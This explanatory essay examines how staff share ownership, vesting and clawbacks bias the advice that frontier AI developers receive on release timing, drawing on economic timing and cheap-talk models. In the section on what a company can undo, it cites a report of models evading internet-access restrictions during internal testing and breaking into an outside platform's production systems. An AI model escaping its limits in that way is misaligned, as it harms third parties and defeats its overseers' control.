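# Staff incentives and the timing of model releases at frontier AI developers

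## The release decision and the people who advise on it

Executives at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, decide when to release a new system outside the company. They rely on advice from the researchers who trained it, the evaluators who tested it for dangerous abilities, and the product managers who will bring it to customers, all of whom know the system far better than the executives do. Many of these staff hold company shares, often as a large part of their pay, and a release can change the value of those shares. They may therefore gain or lose money depending on whether they advise that the system is ready. Economists have studied this kind of advice for decades, mostly outside AI, but much less information from inside AI companies is public.

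### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building and running an AI system into six steps. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model (the trained core of the system) on that data for weeks or months, refine the model for particular uses in post-training, combine it with an interface, filters and other tools, deploy the whole system, and then monitor and update it. The steps overlap. During post-training, developers typically alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specifications, so there is no fixed point at which a model is finished, and someone on the staff has to judge when it is ready.

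The stages that matter for timing are training, internal use, limited access and general release. Internal use starts when the company's own staff begin using the model, for example to write code or run experiments. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist there first. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this exclusive use can be temporary or permanent, so a company may choose never to release a model. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and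 a fifth expected a public release.

Between internal use and general release, a developer may give limited access to chosen outsiders, such as testing firms, other trusted testers, selected customers or a small share of subscribers. It may also launch the system in only some products and countries. Under general release, anyone can sign up to use the system or, in the most open form, download the model itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on how much they disclose, counts seven that describe their release stages publicly.

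A release is any step that lets some or all outsiders use the system. Deployment is broader and also includes real use inside the company. A company can delay training, internal use and release separately. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model, paused general release of new advanced models and announced a waiting period before it would use newly trained models in its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

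### What a company can undo

Stopping a training run wastes money and time but usually does little other harm. Models can, however, cause harm while a developer is still testing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. No choice of release date would have prevented this.

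A company that uses a model internally can withdraw it from staff at any time, but the code the model has written stays in the company's systems, as do any later models it helped build.

If a released model runs on the company's computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface (an API), the company keeps control of the model. Policy researchers call this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. It can also push a repair to every user at once. It can't recall the answers that the model has already given. Some of those may have helped with a crime, and others may have trained a competitor's model, since developers can train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation.

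Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this step as irreversible. Platforms can delete the copies they host, which deters casual misusers, but other people will have stored their own. Nobody can make them install a later repair, and they can remove the safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use or adapt the weights, and hidden fingerprints for tracing modified copies are harder to maintain than in a system that the developer hosts.

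If a company releases a model a month too early, it may be able to repair most of the damage or none of it, depending on the form of the release. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't recover the lost weeks, and a developer that holds a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put back a training run by six weeks, he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An adviser who urges a later date is asking the company to accept a loss that it will feel soon and can roughly estimate. The losses from releasing too early are less certain and may appear months later. Some of them may be external harm, meaning loss to people who aren't the company's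 owners, staff or customers.

### Who knows what, and who decides

Different people know the model best at different stages. During training, researchers know what data went in, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. During internal use, the engineers who work with it every day learn how it tends to behave, and the staff who monitor it see the incidents. Safety evaluators do much of their work in the last weeks before a release, and they know how reliable each result is, which isn't clear from a score on a slide. Product managers know what the company has promised customers, what a competitor seems about to launch and how a delay would hurt the business. The chief executive, who has the authority to decide on the release, usually knows the least detail.

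Outsiders could in principle check what staff report, but so far they do so only in part. Most outside evaluators test a model through an API before release and never see the company's internal systems or how its staff use the model, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In March 2026 an evaluator from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of internal AI agents, the first arrangement of that kind at a frontier developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or re-run failed ones. The European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the model may change during that time. Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro examined an early preview rather than the version that went on general release,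 according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Developers' own safety staff may also be short of time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting test results, calls for developers to state how long those staff had to interpret the results, because in some past releases they had only hours or days.

All of this leaves the executive who sets the date with few ways to check what her own staff tell her.

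Most companies have written procedures for deciding whether a model goes ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks, and ten earned at least half marks for these procedures. Many of the procedures include a release gate, an internal rule or body that a system has to satisfy before release. Scores were far lower for giving anyone the standing to challenge the decision. Eight developers scored zero for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager whose job is risk, and seven scored 10% or less for formal means of challenging management. In most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion and the board did little to challenge it. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from practice, and some companies have since revised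 their documents.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how advice informs release decisions for Apertus, a family of openly published Swiss models developed outside the frontier companies. Before each release, the team's safety and security lead writes a recommendation, which is used with the full test report to decide whether to release the model. Such advice sometimes publicly prevails at frontier companies too. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model over concerns its researchers had raised, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

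### Advisers, decision-makers and bias

The adviser, whom economists call the agent, is a staff member who knows more about a system than the decision-maker and recommends when to release it. The decision-maker, or principal, is the executive or board that sets the date. An adviser has an early bias if she wants an earlier date than the decision-maker would choose with the same information, and a late bias if she wants a later one. Truthful timing is advice that leads to the date the decision-maker would have chosen with the adviser's knowledge.

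At a hypothetical company, the chief executive, Ruth, must set a release date for a new model. Dana, the product manager, knows that a large customer will sign with a competitor unless the model is out by 25 March. Imre, a safety evaluator, knows that one test of the model's ability to break into computer networks gave a worrying result, and that his team can determine by 20 March whether the result is real. We can suppose it turns out to be a false alarm. Ruth would want to release on 20 March if she knew both facts, but she knows neither.

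Dana can sell some of her shares on 10 March, and a launch before then would probably raise their price. She recommends 1 March. She tells Ruth that the customer is impatient but doesn't mention the 25 March deadline, and she describes the unfinished test as routine follow-up. Imre owns few shares, but his name is on the safety report, and if the model does damage, people will ask him why he passed it. He recommends 1 May and lists four further tests, without mentioning that only one of them could change the decision. Neither has lied. If Ruth chooses the midpoint, 31 March, she launches eleven days later than she would otherwise have chosen and loses the customer. The midpoint would have worked if the two biases had been equal and opposite, but Ruth can't see how large either one is.

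Job titles don't reliably predict these biases. Imre may find the worrying result less worrying if he has a large shareholding, and a product manager who has lived through a botched launch may ask for more time than the evaluator does. A preference for waiting can also have motives other than caution. In 12 of their interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers reasoned that a company would withhold its best research models to keep an advantage over competitors.

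Bias is also different from error. An engineer who sincerely believes that two weeks of testing is enough when six are needed is too optimistic. Changing her pay won't make her a better forecaster, though it might make her try harder to find out how much testing is needed.

An adviser's bias is measured against what the decision-maker wants. If Ruth, the decision-maker, cares little about harm to strangers, an unbiased adviser will help her choose a release date that is bad for the strangers, and an adviser biased toward a later release may serve them better.

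### Shares, sales and clawbacks

Dana's recommendation depended on a sale of shares. Equity is pay in company shares or rights to shares, such as an option to buy them later at a price fixed today. It usually vests, meaning it becomes the employee's own, on a schedule that often lasts several years. Many schedules start with a cliff, a period of commonly a year when nothing vests, so someone who leaves a week before it ends gets no shares.

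Shares in a private company are hard to sell. From time to time such a company lets its staff sell some of them to investors at a set price, and for many employees this is the only chance to sell for years. After a stock-market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, staff can in principle sell on ordinary trading days, though companies usually bar them from selling for the first few months.

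The date of a share sale gives staff a reason to care whether good news arrives before or after it. Vesting mainly gives them a reason to stay, but an employee with a lot still to vest also has more to lose from a quarrel with the boss. This is one way pay interacts with reporting lines. If Imre's manager is judged on launches and also writes Imre's performance review, Imre may soften his advice even if he owns few shares.

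Companies have two common remedies when a reward is paid before harm appears. Under deferral, the company pays part of the reward later, so that it can reduce the unpaid part if problems appear. With a clawback, the company pays the reward first and takes it back if harm comes to light. Clawbacks are harder to carry out because the employee may have spent the money or may go to court to keep it.

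### Four kinds of evidence

Whether any of this changes what staff recommend is partly a theoretical question but mostly an empirical one. An economist can model what an adviser knows, how she is rewarded and what she wants, and work out what she would advise. This helps predict which way a pay scheme would bias advice and identify a scheme that would remove the bias. It can't show how strongly pay influences real people, or whether it influences an evaluator with strong convictions at all.

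Experiments can show whether pay or reporting lines affect the advice people give. Researchers assign these conditions at random, so a difference in advice between the groups comes from the assignment or from chance. But participants are often strangers who play for small sums over an hour or so, with no career at stake and no colleagues to disappoint.

Evidence on real careers and real accidents has to come from other industries, where researchers can compare hundreds of companies over many years. But because companies choose their own pay schemes, a finding that firms paying most heavily in shares have the most accidents is hard to interpret. The share-based pay may cause the accidents, or fast growth may cause both. Careful studies therefore look for a rule change or other outside event that altered pay for reasons unrelated to safety. Even then, a result from, say, a drug company with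 a regulator and decades of safety records may not apply to AI developers, which have had neither for long.

Records and cases from the AI companies themselves bear most directly on the question but are the weakest evidence of cause. Filings, contracts and published policies can establish how a company pays its staff and who reports to whom, and so show that an incentive exists, but not whether anyone acted on it. A case report can trace one release from the advice given to the date chosen, but there are few such reports, and the people who supply them have often taken a side in the dispute. Releases that everybody agreed on seldom make the news, so counting conflicts in the published cases would probably overestimate how often they happen. Conflicts over internal use may instead be undercounted, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public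 can see almost nothing of it.

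## Theory: how shares of profit and cost shape the date an adviser recommends

Like Ruth, chief executives in many industries depend on staff who know when a project is ready but may want a different date from the one that suits the company. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, with ordinary companies rather than AI developers in mind. One of their examples is a product manager who wants an early launch because it would enlarge her empire. They found that a decision-maker can learn most of what she needs from an adviser who wants to wait a little too long, but much less from one who wants to go a little too soon.

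### Two thresholds

Suppose an oil company has to choose when to drill a well. Everyone can see the oil price, X, which moves unpredictably around a trend. Only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, θ. Drilling costs I, and the company can do it only once. If it drills when the price is X, it gets:

θX − I

In a model release, X could be what the market currently pays for AI systems, and θ the fraction of X that the new model can earn once customers have found its faults. The cost of releasing it, I, would include the computers that serve users, the support staff, and expected repairs and lawsuits. A model with a hidden flaw has a low θ. The adviser learns θ at the start. Ruth, the decision-maker, knows only that θ is equally likely to take any value between a worst case, θ_min, and 1.

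On release, the adviser gets:

θX − I + b

Here b is the adviser's bias, the extra gain (or loss, if negative) that release brings her. She wants release sooner than the company does if b is positive and later if it is negative.

The company shouldn't release as soon as θX exceeds I. It can release only once, and by waiting it finds out where the market is going. It should release when θX is far enough above I to make up for losing the chance to wait, which happens when X first reaches:

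X_P = β/(β − 1) × I/θ

If the adviser could choose, she would release when X first reached:

X_A = β/(β − 1) × (I − b)/θ

The number β is greater than 1 and solves ½σ²β(β − 1) + gβ − r = 0, where g is the average growth rate of X, σ is its volatility and r is the discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value as it moves further into the future. The discount rate has to be higher than the growth rate, or waiting would always be better. Grenadier and colleagues illustrate the model with a discount rate of 15%, growth of 5% and volatility of 20%. This makes β about 2.09 and β/(β − 1) about 1.92, so the company waits until the release would bring in nearly twice what it costs. The multiple is higher in a more volatile market because there is more to gain by waiting. They suggest reading the 15% as 5% interest plus a 10% yearly chance that the opportunity disappears. If competition raises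 that chance, the multiple falls and the company should release sooner.

The adviser's threshold is (I − b)/I times the company's, however good the model is, because β and θ are the same in both formulas.

### Shares of the gains and shares of the costs

In a footnote, Grenadier and colleagues explain how b could arise from a revenue-sharing agreement. The company invests a sum Î and keeps a fraction α_P of what the project earns. The adviser puts in effort that costs her ê and keeps a fraction α_A. On release, the company gets α_P θX − Î and the adviser gets α_A θX − ê.

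Dividing a person's payoff by a fixed number doesn't change the date she likes best. If we divide the company's payoff by α_P, we get θX − Î/α_P. If we divide the adviser's by α_A, we get θX − ê/α_A. These match the two payoffs in the model if I = Î/α_P and I − b = ê/α_A, so:

b = Î/α_P − ê/α_A

The bias is zero only when ê/α_A equals Î/α_P, which means that the adviser's share of the costs matches her share of the gains. Suppose the company keeps 90% of the gains and puts in 90, so that I = 100, while the adviser keeps 10%. Her bias then depends on her own cost:

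| Adviser's cost (ê) | Her share of total cost | Bias (b) | Her threshold compared with the company's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 | the same |
| 2 | about 2% | 80 | a fifth |
| 15 | about 14% | −50 | one and a half times |

These are levels of X, so the gap in time depends on how fast X rises. If X doubled steadily every six months, an adviser with b = 80 would want to release about 14 months earlier than the company, and one with b = −50 about three and a half months later.

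In the paper, ê is effort, but the formula also works for other costs. Suppose Dana, the product manager, holds shares that would eventually lose 10 in value because of repairs, refunds and lawsuits. If she can sell soon after the launch, before most of these costs affect the price, she may bear only 2, which makes b = 80. Suppose Imre, the safety evaluator, has the same shares and keeps them. He bears the full 10, plus perhaps 5 for the risk that people will blame him if the model does damage, which makes b = −50.

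On these assumptions, the size of Dana's shareholding doesn't affect her bias. With 0.1% of the gains instead of 10%, she would gain and lose a hundredth as much and still want the same date. Imre's shareholding does affect his bias, because his fear of blame is worth 5 to him however many shares he has. That fear moves his bias by 50 if he has 10% of the gains, and by 25 if he has 20%. So giving safety staff more shares brings their preferred date closer to the company's, provided they have to hold the shares until the costs appear. If they can sell early, more shares may make them want to release too soon. Losses to outsiders appear in neither payoff, so b = 0 means only that the adviser wants the date that suits the company.

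Impatience can also create a bias. In *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko give the adviser and the company identical payoffs but different discount rates, and find that an adviser who discounts the future more heavily than the company behaves like one with an early bias. An employee who plans to leave within the year, or who needs cash for a house, could be this impatient without any unusual pay arrangement.

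### Why Ruth can believe Imre but not Dana

Grenadier and colleagues use a simpler example, with no market price and no discounting, to show how the direction of the bias matters. The best date for the company is equally likely to fall anywhere between time 1 and time 2, and only the adviser knows it. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the release date and the date it prefers. The adviser's preferred date is an eighth of a unit after the company's if b = −1/8, and an eighth before it if b = 1/8. If one unit of time is 80 days, the best date for Ruth lies between day 80 and day 160, Imre wants to release ten days after it, and Dana wants to release ten days before it.

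Imre says "wait" until his own preferred date and then says "release". If he says it on day 130, Ruth works out that the best date was day 120. She can't go back and release then, and every further day makes things worse, so she releases at once. Since Imre gets exactly the date he wants, he has no reason to mislead her. Ruth has the formal authority, but Imre in effect sets the date until day 150. If he still hasn't said "release" by then, she knows that the best date is between day 140 and day 160, so she releases on day 150 whatever he says.

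Suppose Dana is equally frank and says "release" on day 110, the date she prefers. Ruth works out that the best date is day 120 and waits another ten days. Dana expects this, so she says "release" earlier. Ruth anticipates that and discounts the advice further, and soon she can learn nothing from an exact recommendation by Dana.

Dana can still tell Ruth whether the best date is before or after day 140. If it's before, Ruth releases on day 110, the middle of the range that remains, and otherwise on day 150. If the best date is exactly day 140, Dana would like day 130, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie. (The appendix to the published article has the dividing lines for early and late bias the wrong way round. It puts the line for an early-biased adviser at 1¼, or day 100, where she wouldn't be indifferent between the two dates.)

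Grenadier and colleagues don't calculate how far Ruth ends up from the best date, but we can work it out from their example. The table gives the typical error in days (the square root of the average squared error).

| Who decides | Imre advises (ten days late) | Dana advises (ten days early) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with no advice | 23 | 23 |
| Ruth, after one conversation at the start | 15 | 15 |
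| Ruth, with advice throughout | 9 | 15 |
| The adviser | 10 | 10 |
| The adviser, within a limit set by Ruth | 9 | 9 |

A single conversation at the start works equally well with Imre or Dana. Continuing to talk helps only with Imre, because he can hold back his advice until it's too late for Ruth to do anything but follow it. The limit in the bottom row is a latest date of day 150 for Imre and an earliest date of day 90 for Dana.

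Ruth learns everything Imre knows, but ten days late, so his advice isn't what the previous section called truthful timing. In the full model, with b = −50, she would release when X was one and a half times the level she would have chosen with his knowledge. Grenadier and colleagues show that she still can't do better unless she can pay him to change his advice. This holds even if she can commit in advance to any rule for turning his advice into a date.

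### How much bias is too much

In this model, an early-biased adviser doesn't make releases early on average, because Ruth knows about the bias and allows for it. But she loses detail, because Dana can only sort AI models into broad groups. With the illustrative numbers I = 100 and θ anywhere between 0 and 1, an adviser with b = 20 gives the same recommendation for every AI model with θ above about 0.39. Those between 0.15 and 0.39 form the next group, and so on down. Ruth releases each group at the threshold that suits it on average, so the best AI models in the group go out too late and the worst too early. With b = 80, the top group runs from about 0.06 to 1, so Ruth learns almost nothing from Dana's recommendation.

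The groups are broader when waiting is more valuable to the company, because Ruth then has more reason to hold off after Dana says "release". According to Grenadier and colleagues, early-biased advice is therefore less informative when volatility is higher or growth is faster, and more informative when the discount rate is higher. So Dana's advice is less informative in a fast-growing, uncertain market, but fear that a competitor will release first may make it more informative. AI developers face all three conditions, and we can't use the model to determine which matters most without figures for each.

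There is also a bias beyond which the decision-maker ignores the adviser completely. Early or late, it is:

I × (1 − θ_min)/(1 + θ_min)

The largest bias Ruth will tolerate, in either direction, equals I if the worst possible model is worthless (θ_min = 0), and a third of I if the worst is half as good as the best. This limit falls as θ_min rises because Ruth has less to learn from the adviser. With I = 100, she ignores an adviser with b = 80 once θ_min reaches one ninth, and an adviser with b = −50 once it reaches one third. When she ignores the adviser, she releases at the threshold that suits an average model. An executive who has already seen most of the test results should therefore tolerate less bias in an adviser than an executive who has seen none.

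Below the limit, Ruth waits only a limited time for a late-biased adviser to recommend release. If θ_min is 0.1 and b = −50, she waits for Imre's recommendation until X reaches about 960, five times the level at which she would release the best possible model, and then releases without it. Only models with θ below 0.3 are still unreleased at that point. She stops waiting sooner if Imre is more biased.

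Imre's delay also shrinks if Ruth might find out θ by herself. In an extension of the model, Grenadier and colleagues let news reach the decision-maker at random times and reveal what the adviser knows. Once the news arrives, Ruth can release on the date she prefers. Before it arrives, Imre recommends release sooner than he otherwise would, because he has less to gain from holding out if she may act without him. At an AI developer the news might come from an outside evaluator, so an outside test could shorten an internal adviser's delay before it has found anything.

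### Letting the adviser decide

Ruth could let the adviser choose the date. Earlier work on one-off decisions, such as how large a project should be, had found that delegating is better than asking for advice when the adviser's bias is small, whichever way it runs. Grenadier and colleagues found that for timing this is true only of an early bias. Ruth never gains by letting Imre decide, because she already follows his advice and keeps the right to stop waiting. If she lets Dana decide, the release comes too soon, but the choice of date makes full use of what Dana knows. That is worthwhile when Dana's bias is small, but Ruth should keep the decision when it is large. In a 2015 working paper, *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko concluded that it is never best to delegate a plant closure but may be best to delegate a product launch.

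Ruth can do better still by keeping the decision at first and handing it to Dana later. The best time to hand it over is when X first reaches β/(β − 1) × (I + b), as long as the bias is below the limit at which Ruth would ignore Dana. With I = 100 and b = 20, that is about 230. Ruth would have released the best possible model at 192 if she had known how good it was, and Dana would have released it at 153. Once Dana has the decision, she releases any model with θ above two thirds at once and holds the others until they reach her own threshold. The company therefore releases its very best models somewhat late but times the rest much better. The larger the bias, the longer Ruth should wait. With b = 80 she hands over at about 345, which leaves Dana almost nothing to decide and is not far below the 384 at which Ruth would release with no advice at all.

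This works much like a minimum testing period, after which the product team can launch when it likes. In the model, however, nobody learns anything during the wait. The wait serves only to rule out the dates at which Dana's bias does the most harm, so its length depends on how much she has to gain from an early launch, not on how long the tests take. A real testing period also produces information, which is a further reason to have one. A fixed number of weeks is cruder than the rule in the model, which depends on market conditions.

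Handing the decision to Dana works only if Ruth doesn't take it back. Whenever Dana wants to release, Ruth would rather wait a little longer, and if Dana expects Ruth to step in, Dana will go back to exaggerating. A company whose chief executive can call off any launch on the day would find it hard to make the handover firm. The handover is also good only for the company's own payoff. Outsiders who would bear part of the harm have no reason to want Dana in charge.

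### A neutral adviser and an eager executive

Executives can also be biased toward releasing early. A chief executive may want to launch before a stock-market listing, or her reputation may depend on the launch. Grenadier and colleagues point out that an unbiased adviser can then correct her, even though she keeps all the authority.

Suppose that releasing a model costs the company 100, but Ruth, who is thinking of the headlines, acts as if it cost 60. Imre is unbiased and uses the true figure, so from Ruth's point of view he is a late-biased adviser with b = −40. When he says "release", she thinks the best time has already passed and releases at once, which is the right time for the company. If θ_min is 0, this works as long as Ruth counts more than half of the true cost. If she counts less, she ignores his advice and releases on her own guess. If θ_min is higher, she also stops waiting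 at some point, so his advice no longer corrects her timing for the models that need the longest delay.

Imre doesn't need a veto for this to work, but Ruth must not know θ herself. Ruth would prefer an adviser who shared her enthusiasm, because he would tell her everything and she could release on exactly the date she wanted. An executive biased toward early release therefore has a reason to choose a safety adviser who shares her bias. A board that wants the correction would have to appoint the adviser itself, or at least protect whoever holds the job.

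### Paying the adviser to agree

If an adviser's bias comes from pay, the company may be able to correct it with further payments. In their online appendix, Grenadier and colleagues test two simple schemes, which pay a late-biased adviser a lump sum on release and an early-biased adviser a steady allowance until release.

With I = 100 and b = −50, a lump sum of 25 would remove the disagreement, since release would then cost each side 125. But the company would have to pay the 25 even if the adviser's delay would have done little damage, and it always does better to pay less than the full amount. With the illustrative numbers, it should pay nothing unless the late bias is larger than about 92% of I. With b = 80 and a discount rate of 15%, an allowance of 6 a year would also remove the disagreement. But if release is still a long way off, the company would be paying for years, and the best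 allowance is zero. Even when the best allowance isn't zero, in the paper's numerical examples it is too small to end the disagreement.

This result depends on the basic model's assumption that the adviser gains as much from the release as the company does, which isn't true of most employees. Under that assumption, a payment of 1 moves her preferred date about as much as it moves the company's, in the opposite direction. An adviser with a small share of the gains is much cheaper to influence. For the adviser with 10% of the gains and a cost of 15, a payment of 4.5 on release would bring her into line with the company. Repeating the calculation for this case, with θ_min = 0, gives a best payment for the company of about 4, which cuts her bias from −50 to about −6. The company still stops short of full agreement, but the remaining conflict is small, so we should be cautious about concluding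 from the model that simple bonuses are useless.

More elaborate contracts can go further. *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information* (Grenadier and Wang, 2005) studies contracts that reward managers for both effort and truthful reporting. Companies may still prefer to rely on advice. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko argue that employees make many decisions, and that a contract setting a payment for every possible outcome of each one would cost too much to write.

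### Where a model release differs

In the model, there is one irreversible act, the adviser knows everything from the start, and everyone can see the adviser's bias. None of these assumptions is quite true of an AI release.

A company that hosts its own model can release it in stages and withdraw it later. Imre's advice should remain believable, because its credibility depends on Ruth's inability to recover lost time, which staged release doesn't change. Staged release helps Ruth more with Dana's advice. When Dana says "release" and Ruth has doubts, Ruth can give the model to fifty customers and learn something about θ herself.

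Advice may also be more honest when there are several decisions. Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2011) found that a biased adviser can reveal the full truth over repeated conversations with a decision-maker, which is impossible in a single conversation. The adviser can make later information depend on how the decision-maker responded to earlier information, which improves incentives and the flow of information. For example, Dana might tell Ruth the customer's real deadline only after Ruth acted on her advice about the first stage. The result is about advice in general, and nobody seems to have worked out what it implies for staged launches.

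Releasing in stages can also make Dana's bias largest at the first stage, when Ruth knows least. If the company announces the model when the first customers get it, the share price may rise that day, and Dana will have most of what she wanted before the later stages begin. Publishing a model's weights is still a single irreversible step, however many stages come before it.

A company that can withdraw a model must also decide when to do so, and the same person may be biased the other way on that decision. In the online appendix, Grenadier and colleagues find the same asymmetry when the company is deciding when to shut down a project. Dana, who wanted to launch early, would probably want to withdraw late. Ruth would therefore follow her advice, but Dana would recommend withdrawal later than the company would have liked. A company that relies on the product team to say when to withdraw a faulty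 model can expect that delay, even if the team eventually tells it the truth.

The adviser also doesn't know everything at the start. Imre has a worrying test result and won't know what it means until 20 March. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* leaves this out, but *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies a biased agent who decides what information to disclose and when, as a drug company does when it runs trials for a regulator. If he wants to delay the decision, his best plan is to promise full disclosure at a later date, but the promise is credible only if his bias is small. Otherwise he discloses the information gradually. If he wants an early decision, he can't keep quiet and discloses at once, which leaves him worse off.

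Dana's opinion that the model is ready is worth little to Ruth because Dana is biased towards an early release, but the same bias gives her a reason to hand over favourable test results quickly. Ruth might therefore do better to ask her for results than for a date. The danger with Imre is that he releases his findings one at a time, so that each gives Ruth a reason to wait for the next.

Evidence is less useful if staff can fake it. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) considers a decision-maker who waits for evidence before choosing between a safe and a risky option, when an agent who favours the risky one can fabricate the evidence. Under some conditions she gains by handing the decision to an intermediary who values the safe option slightly less than she does. The intermediary is willing to wait longer, and the agent puts off faking. If shelving a model is the safe option, this suggests that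 the best person to decide on its release may sometimes be slightly less keen on shelving it than the chief executive is. The result holds only if the difference between them is small.

Staged release also changes when evidence arrives, because each stage produces results that reach Ruth through customer complaints, usage figures and outside testers, without passing through Imre or Dana. These results resemble the random news in the extended model, so they should bring forward a late-biased adviser's recommendation. Grenadier and colleagues didn't work out the effect on an early-biased adviser, but it seems likely to restrain her too, since Ruth can soon check an exaggerated claim about the model.

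Ruth also has to know each adviser's bias, because in the model she corrects for it by subtracting ten days from Imre's date and adding ten to Dana's. In practice she may know how many shares each of them holds and when they can sell, but she can't look up how much Imre fears blame or how badly Dana wants a promotion. She may not even know the direction of the bias. If Imre has quietly accepted a job that starts in May, he may want the AI model released before he leaves. When he says "release", Ruth can then no longer assume that the best date has already passed, so she loses her reason to believe him.

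Smirnov and Starkov (2019), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, studied a forecaster who cares about his reputation and is the only one who knows how competent he is, and found that earlier reports are more credible. In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, by contrast, Ruth can rely on Imre because he speaks late. If she doubts his judgement as well as his motives, she can't tell from a late recommendation whether he was holding out for his own date or didn't know the right one.

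Staged release gives Ruth some way to estimate the bias in Dana's advice. If Dana predicts before each stage how many customers will complain, and the actual number is always twice her prediction, Ruth can start to correct for it. This takes several releases, and Dana's incentives have to stay roughly the same throughout. A share sale or stock-market listing can change those incentives within a few weeks, making Ruth's estimate out of date just when the most money is at stake.

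## Theory: payments that bring out a truthful date

In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, Dana loses nothing by recommending release too early. If Ruth can pay for advice, she can try to set the payments so that Dana does better by recommending release when the AI model is ready and delay when it isn't.

### Paying an adviser to say "wait"

Suppose Dana's shares will gain $300,000 if the company releases the model now instead of later. Under a clawback clause, the company takes $500,000 from her if trouble follows. Only Dana knows whether the model is ready. If it is, the chance of trouble is 5%, so she expects to lose $25,000 to the clawback and gain $275,000 overall from a release now. If it isn't, the chance is 40%, so she expects to lose $200,000 and gain $100,000 overall.

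Ruth offers Dana $150,000 for advising "wait". Dana refuses the money if the model is ready and takes it if it isn't, so Ruth learns which is true. Any sum between $100,000 and $275,000 would work, so Ruth needs to offer only slightly more than $100,000. Without the clawback, a release now would be worth $300,000 to Dana in both cases. She would take any offer above that sum and refuse any below it, so Ruth could not learn from her choice whether the model was ready.

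The width of the working range is the clawback multiplied by the difference between the two chances of trouble, which here is $500,000 × 35%, or $175,000. If Dana has spent some of the money and the company can recover only $300,000, the width falls to $105,000. If the trouble is equally likely either way, such as a lawsuit that a competitor brings after every launch, the width is zero and Ruth learns nothing from the clawback.

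In practice the chance of trouble could be any figure. If Ruth offers a payment w for waiting, Dana takes it when the chance of trouble is above:

(300,000 − w)/500,000

Ruth can therefore choose the level of risk at which Dana switches. If an immediate release would bring the company $2 million and trouble would cost it $10 million, Ruth wants to wait whenever the chance of trouble is above 20%, so she should offer $200,000. This ignores the payments to Dana, which are small beside those sums. If Ruth offered $150,000, Dana would recommend release at any risk up to 30%.

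A clawback above $750,000 would make the payment unnecessary, because Dana would then lose on average by recommending an unready model. But that is two and a half times what she stands to gain, and she may not have that much money.

The scheme works only if trouble appears while the clause still applies and a court could agree that it was trouble. Dana also has to take a possible loss next year as seriously as a gain today, an assumption researchers have tested in experiments with deferred pay. And Ruth can't repeat the offer at every monthly review, because Dana could then collect $150,000 a month for delaying a finished model, as long as the gain on the shares was still there the next month.

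### Paying by the date

Ruth could pay Dana according to the date alone, without waiting to see whether trouble follows. In the earlier example, the best date is somewhere between day 80 and day 160, and Dana wants to release ten days before it. Suppose missing her preferred date by some number of days costs Dana $100 times the square of that number, so a ten-day miss costs her $10,000. Ruth would never release before day 80, so from then on she pays Dana $2,000 for each day that passes before Dana says "release".

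On the best date, Dana is already ten days past the date she wanted, and each further day would cost her about $2,000, which the allowance just covers. A day earlier, waiting costs her less than the allowance, and a day later it costs more. So Dana says "release" on the best date, whatever it turns out to be. On average Ruth pays for 40 days, or $80,000. With Imre, who wants to release ten days late, Ruth would instead offer a bonus that shrinks by $2,000 a day.

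Kruse and Strack (2015) show in *Optimal Stopping with Private Information* that a payment based only on the date the agent stops can produce cut-off rules and no other decision rules, under a condition they call dynamic single crossing. With a cut-off rule, the agent stops when what she privately observes first reaches a threshold, which can change over time. For a release, the condition would roughly mean that the better the adviser's private evidence looks, the more she gains by releasing now instead of a little later.

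This is because everyone who says "release" on a given day gets the same payment. Suppose Ruth wanted Dana to release models that score 50 on some private measure but hold back those that score 90. If Dana gains more from releasing a 90 today than from releasing a 50, any payment that persuades her to release the 50 will also persuade her to release the 90.

This matters if the private measure is how capable the model is. Dana is likely to be most eager to launch the most capable model, because customers will want it most. Ruth may be happy to release a weak or moderately good model but want to hold back one that can break into computer networks. She would then be releasing models Dana is less eager to launch and holding back the one Dana is most eager to launch, and no schedule of dates and payments will produce that result. She would need to base payments on something else as well, such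 as a test result or the absence of trouble.

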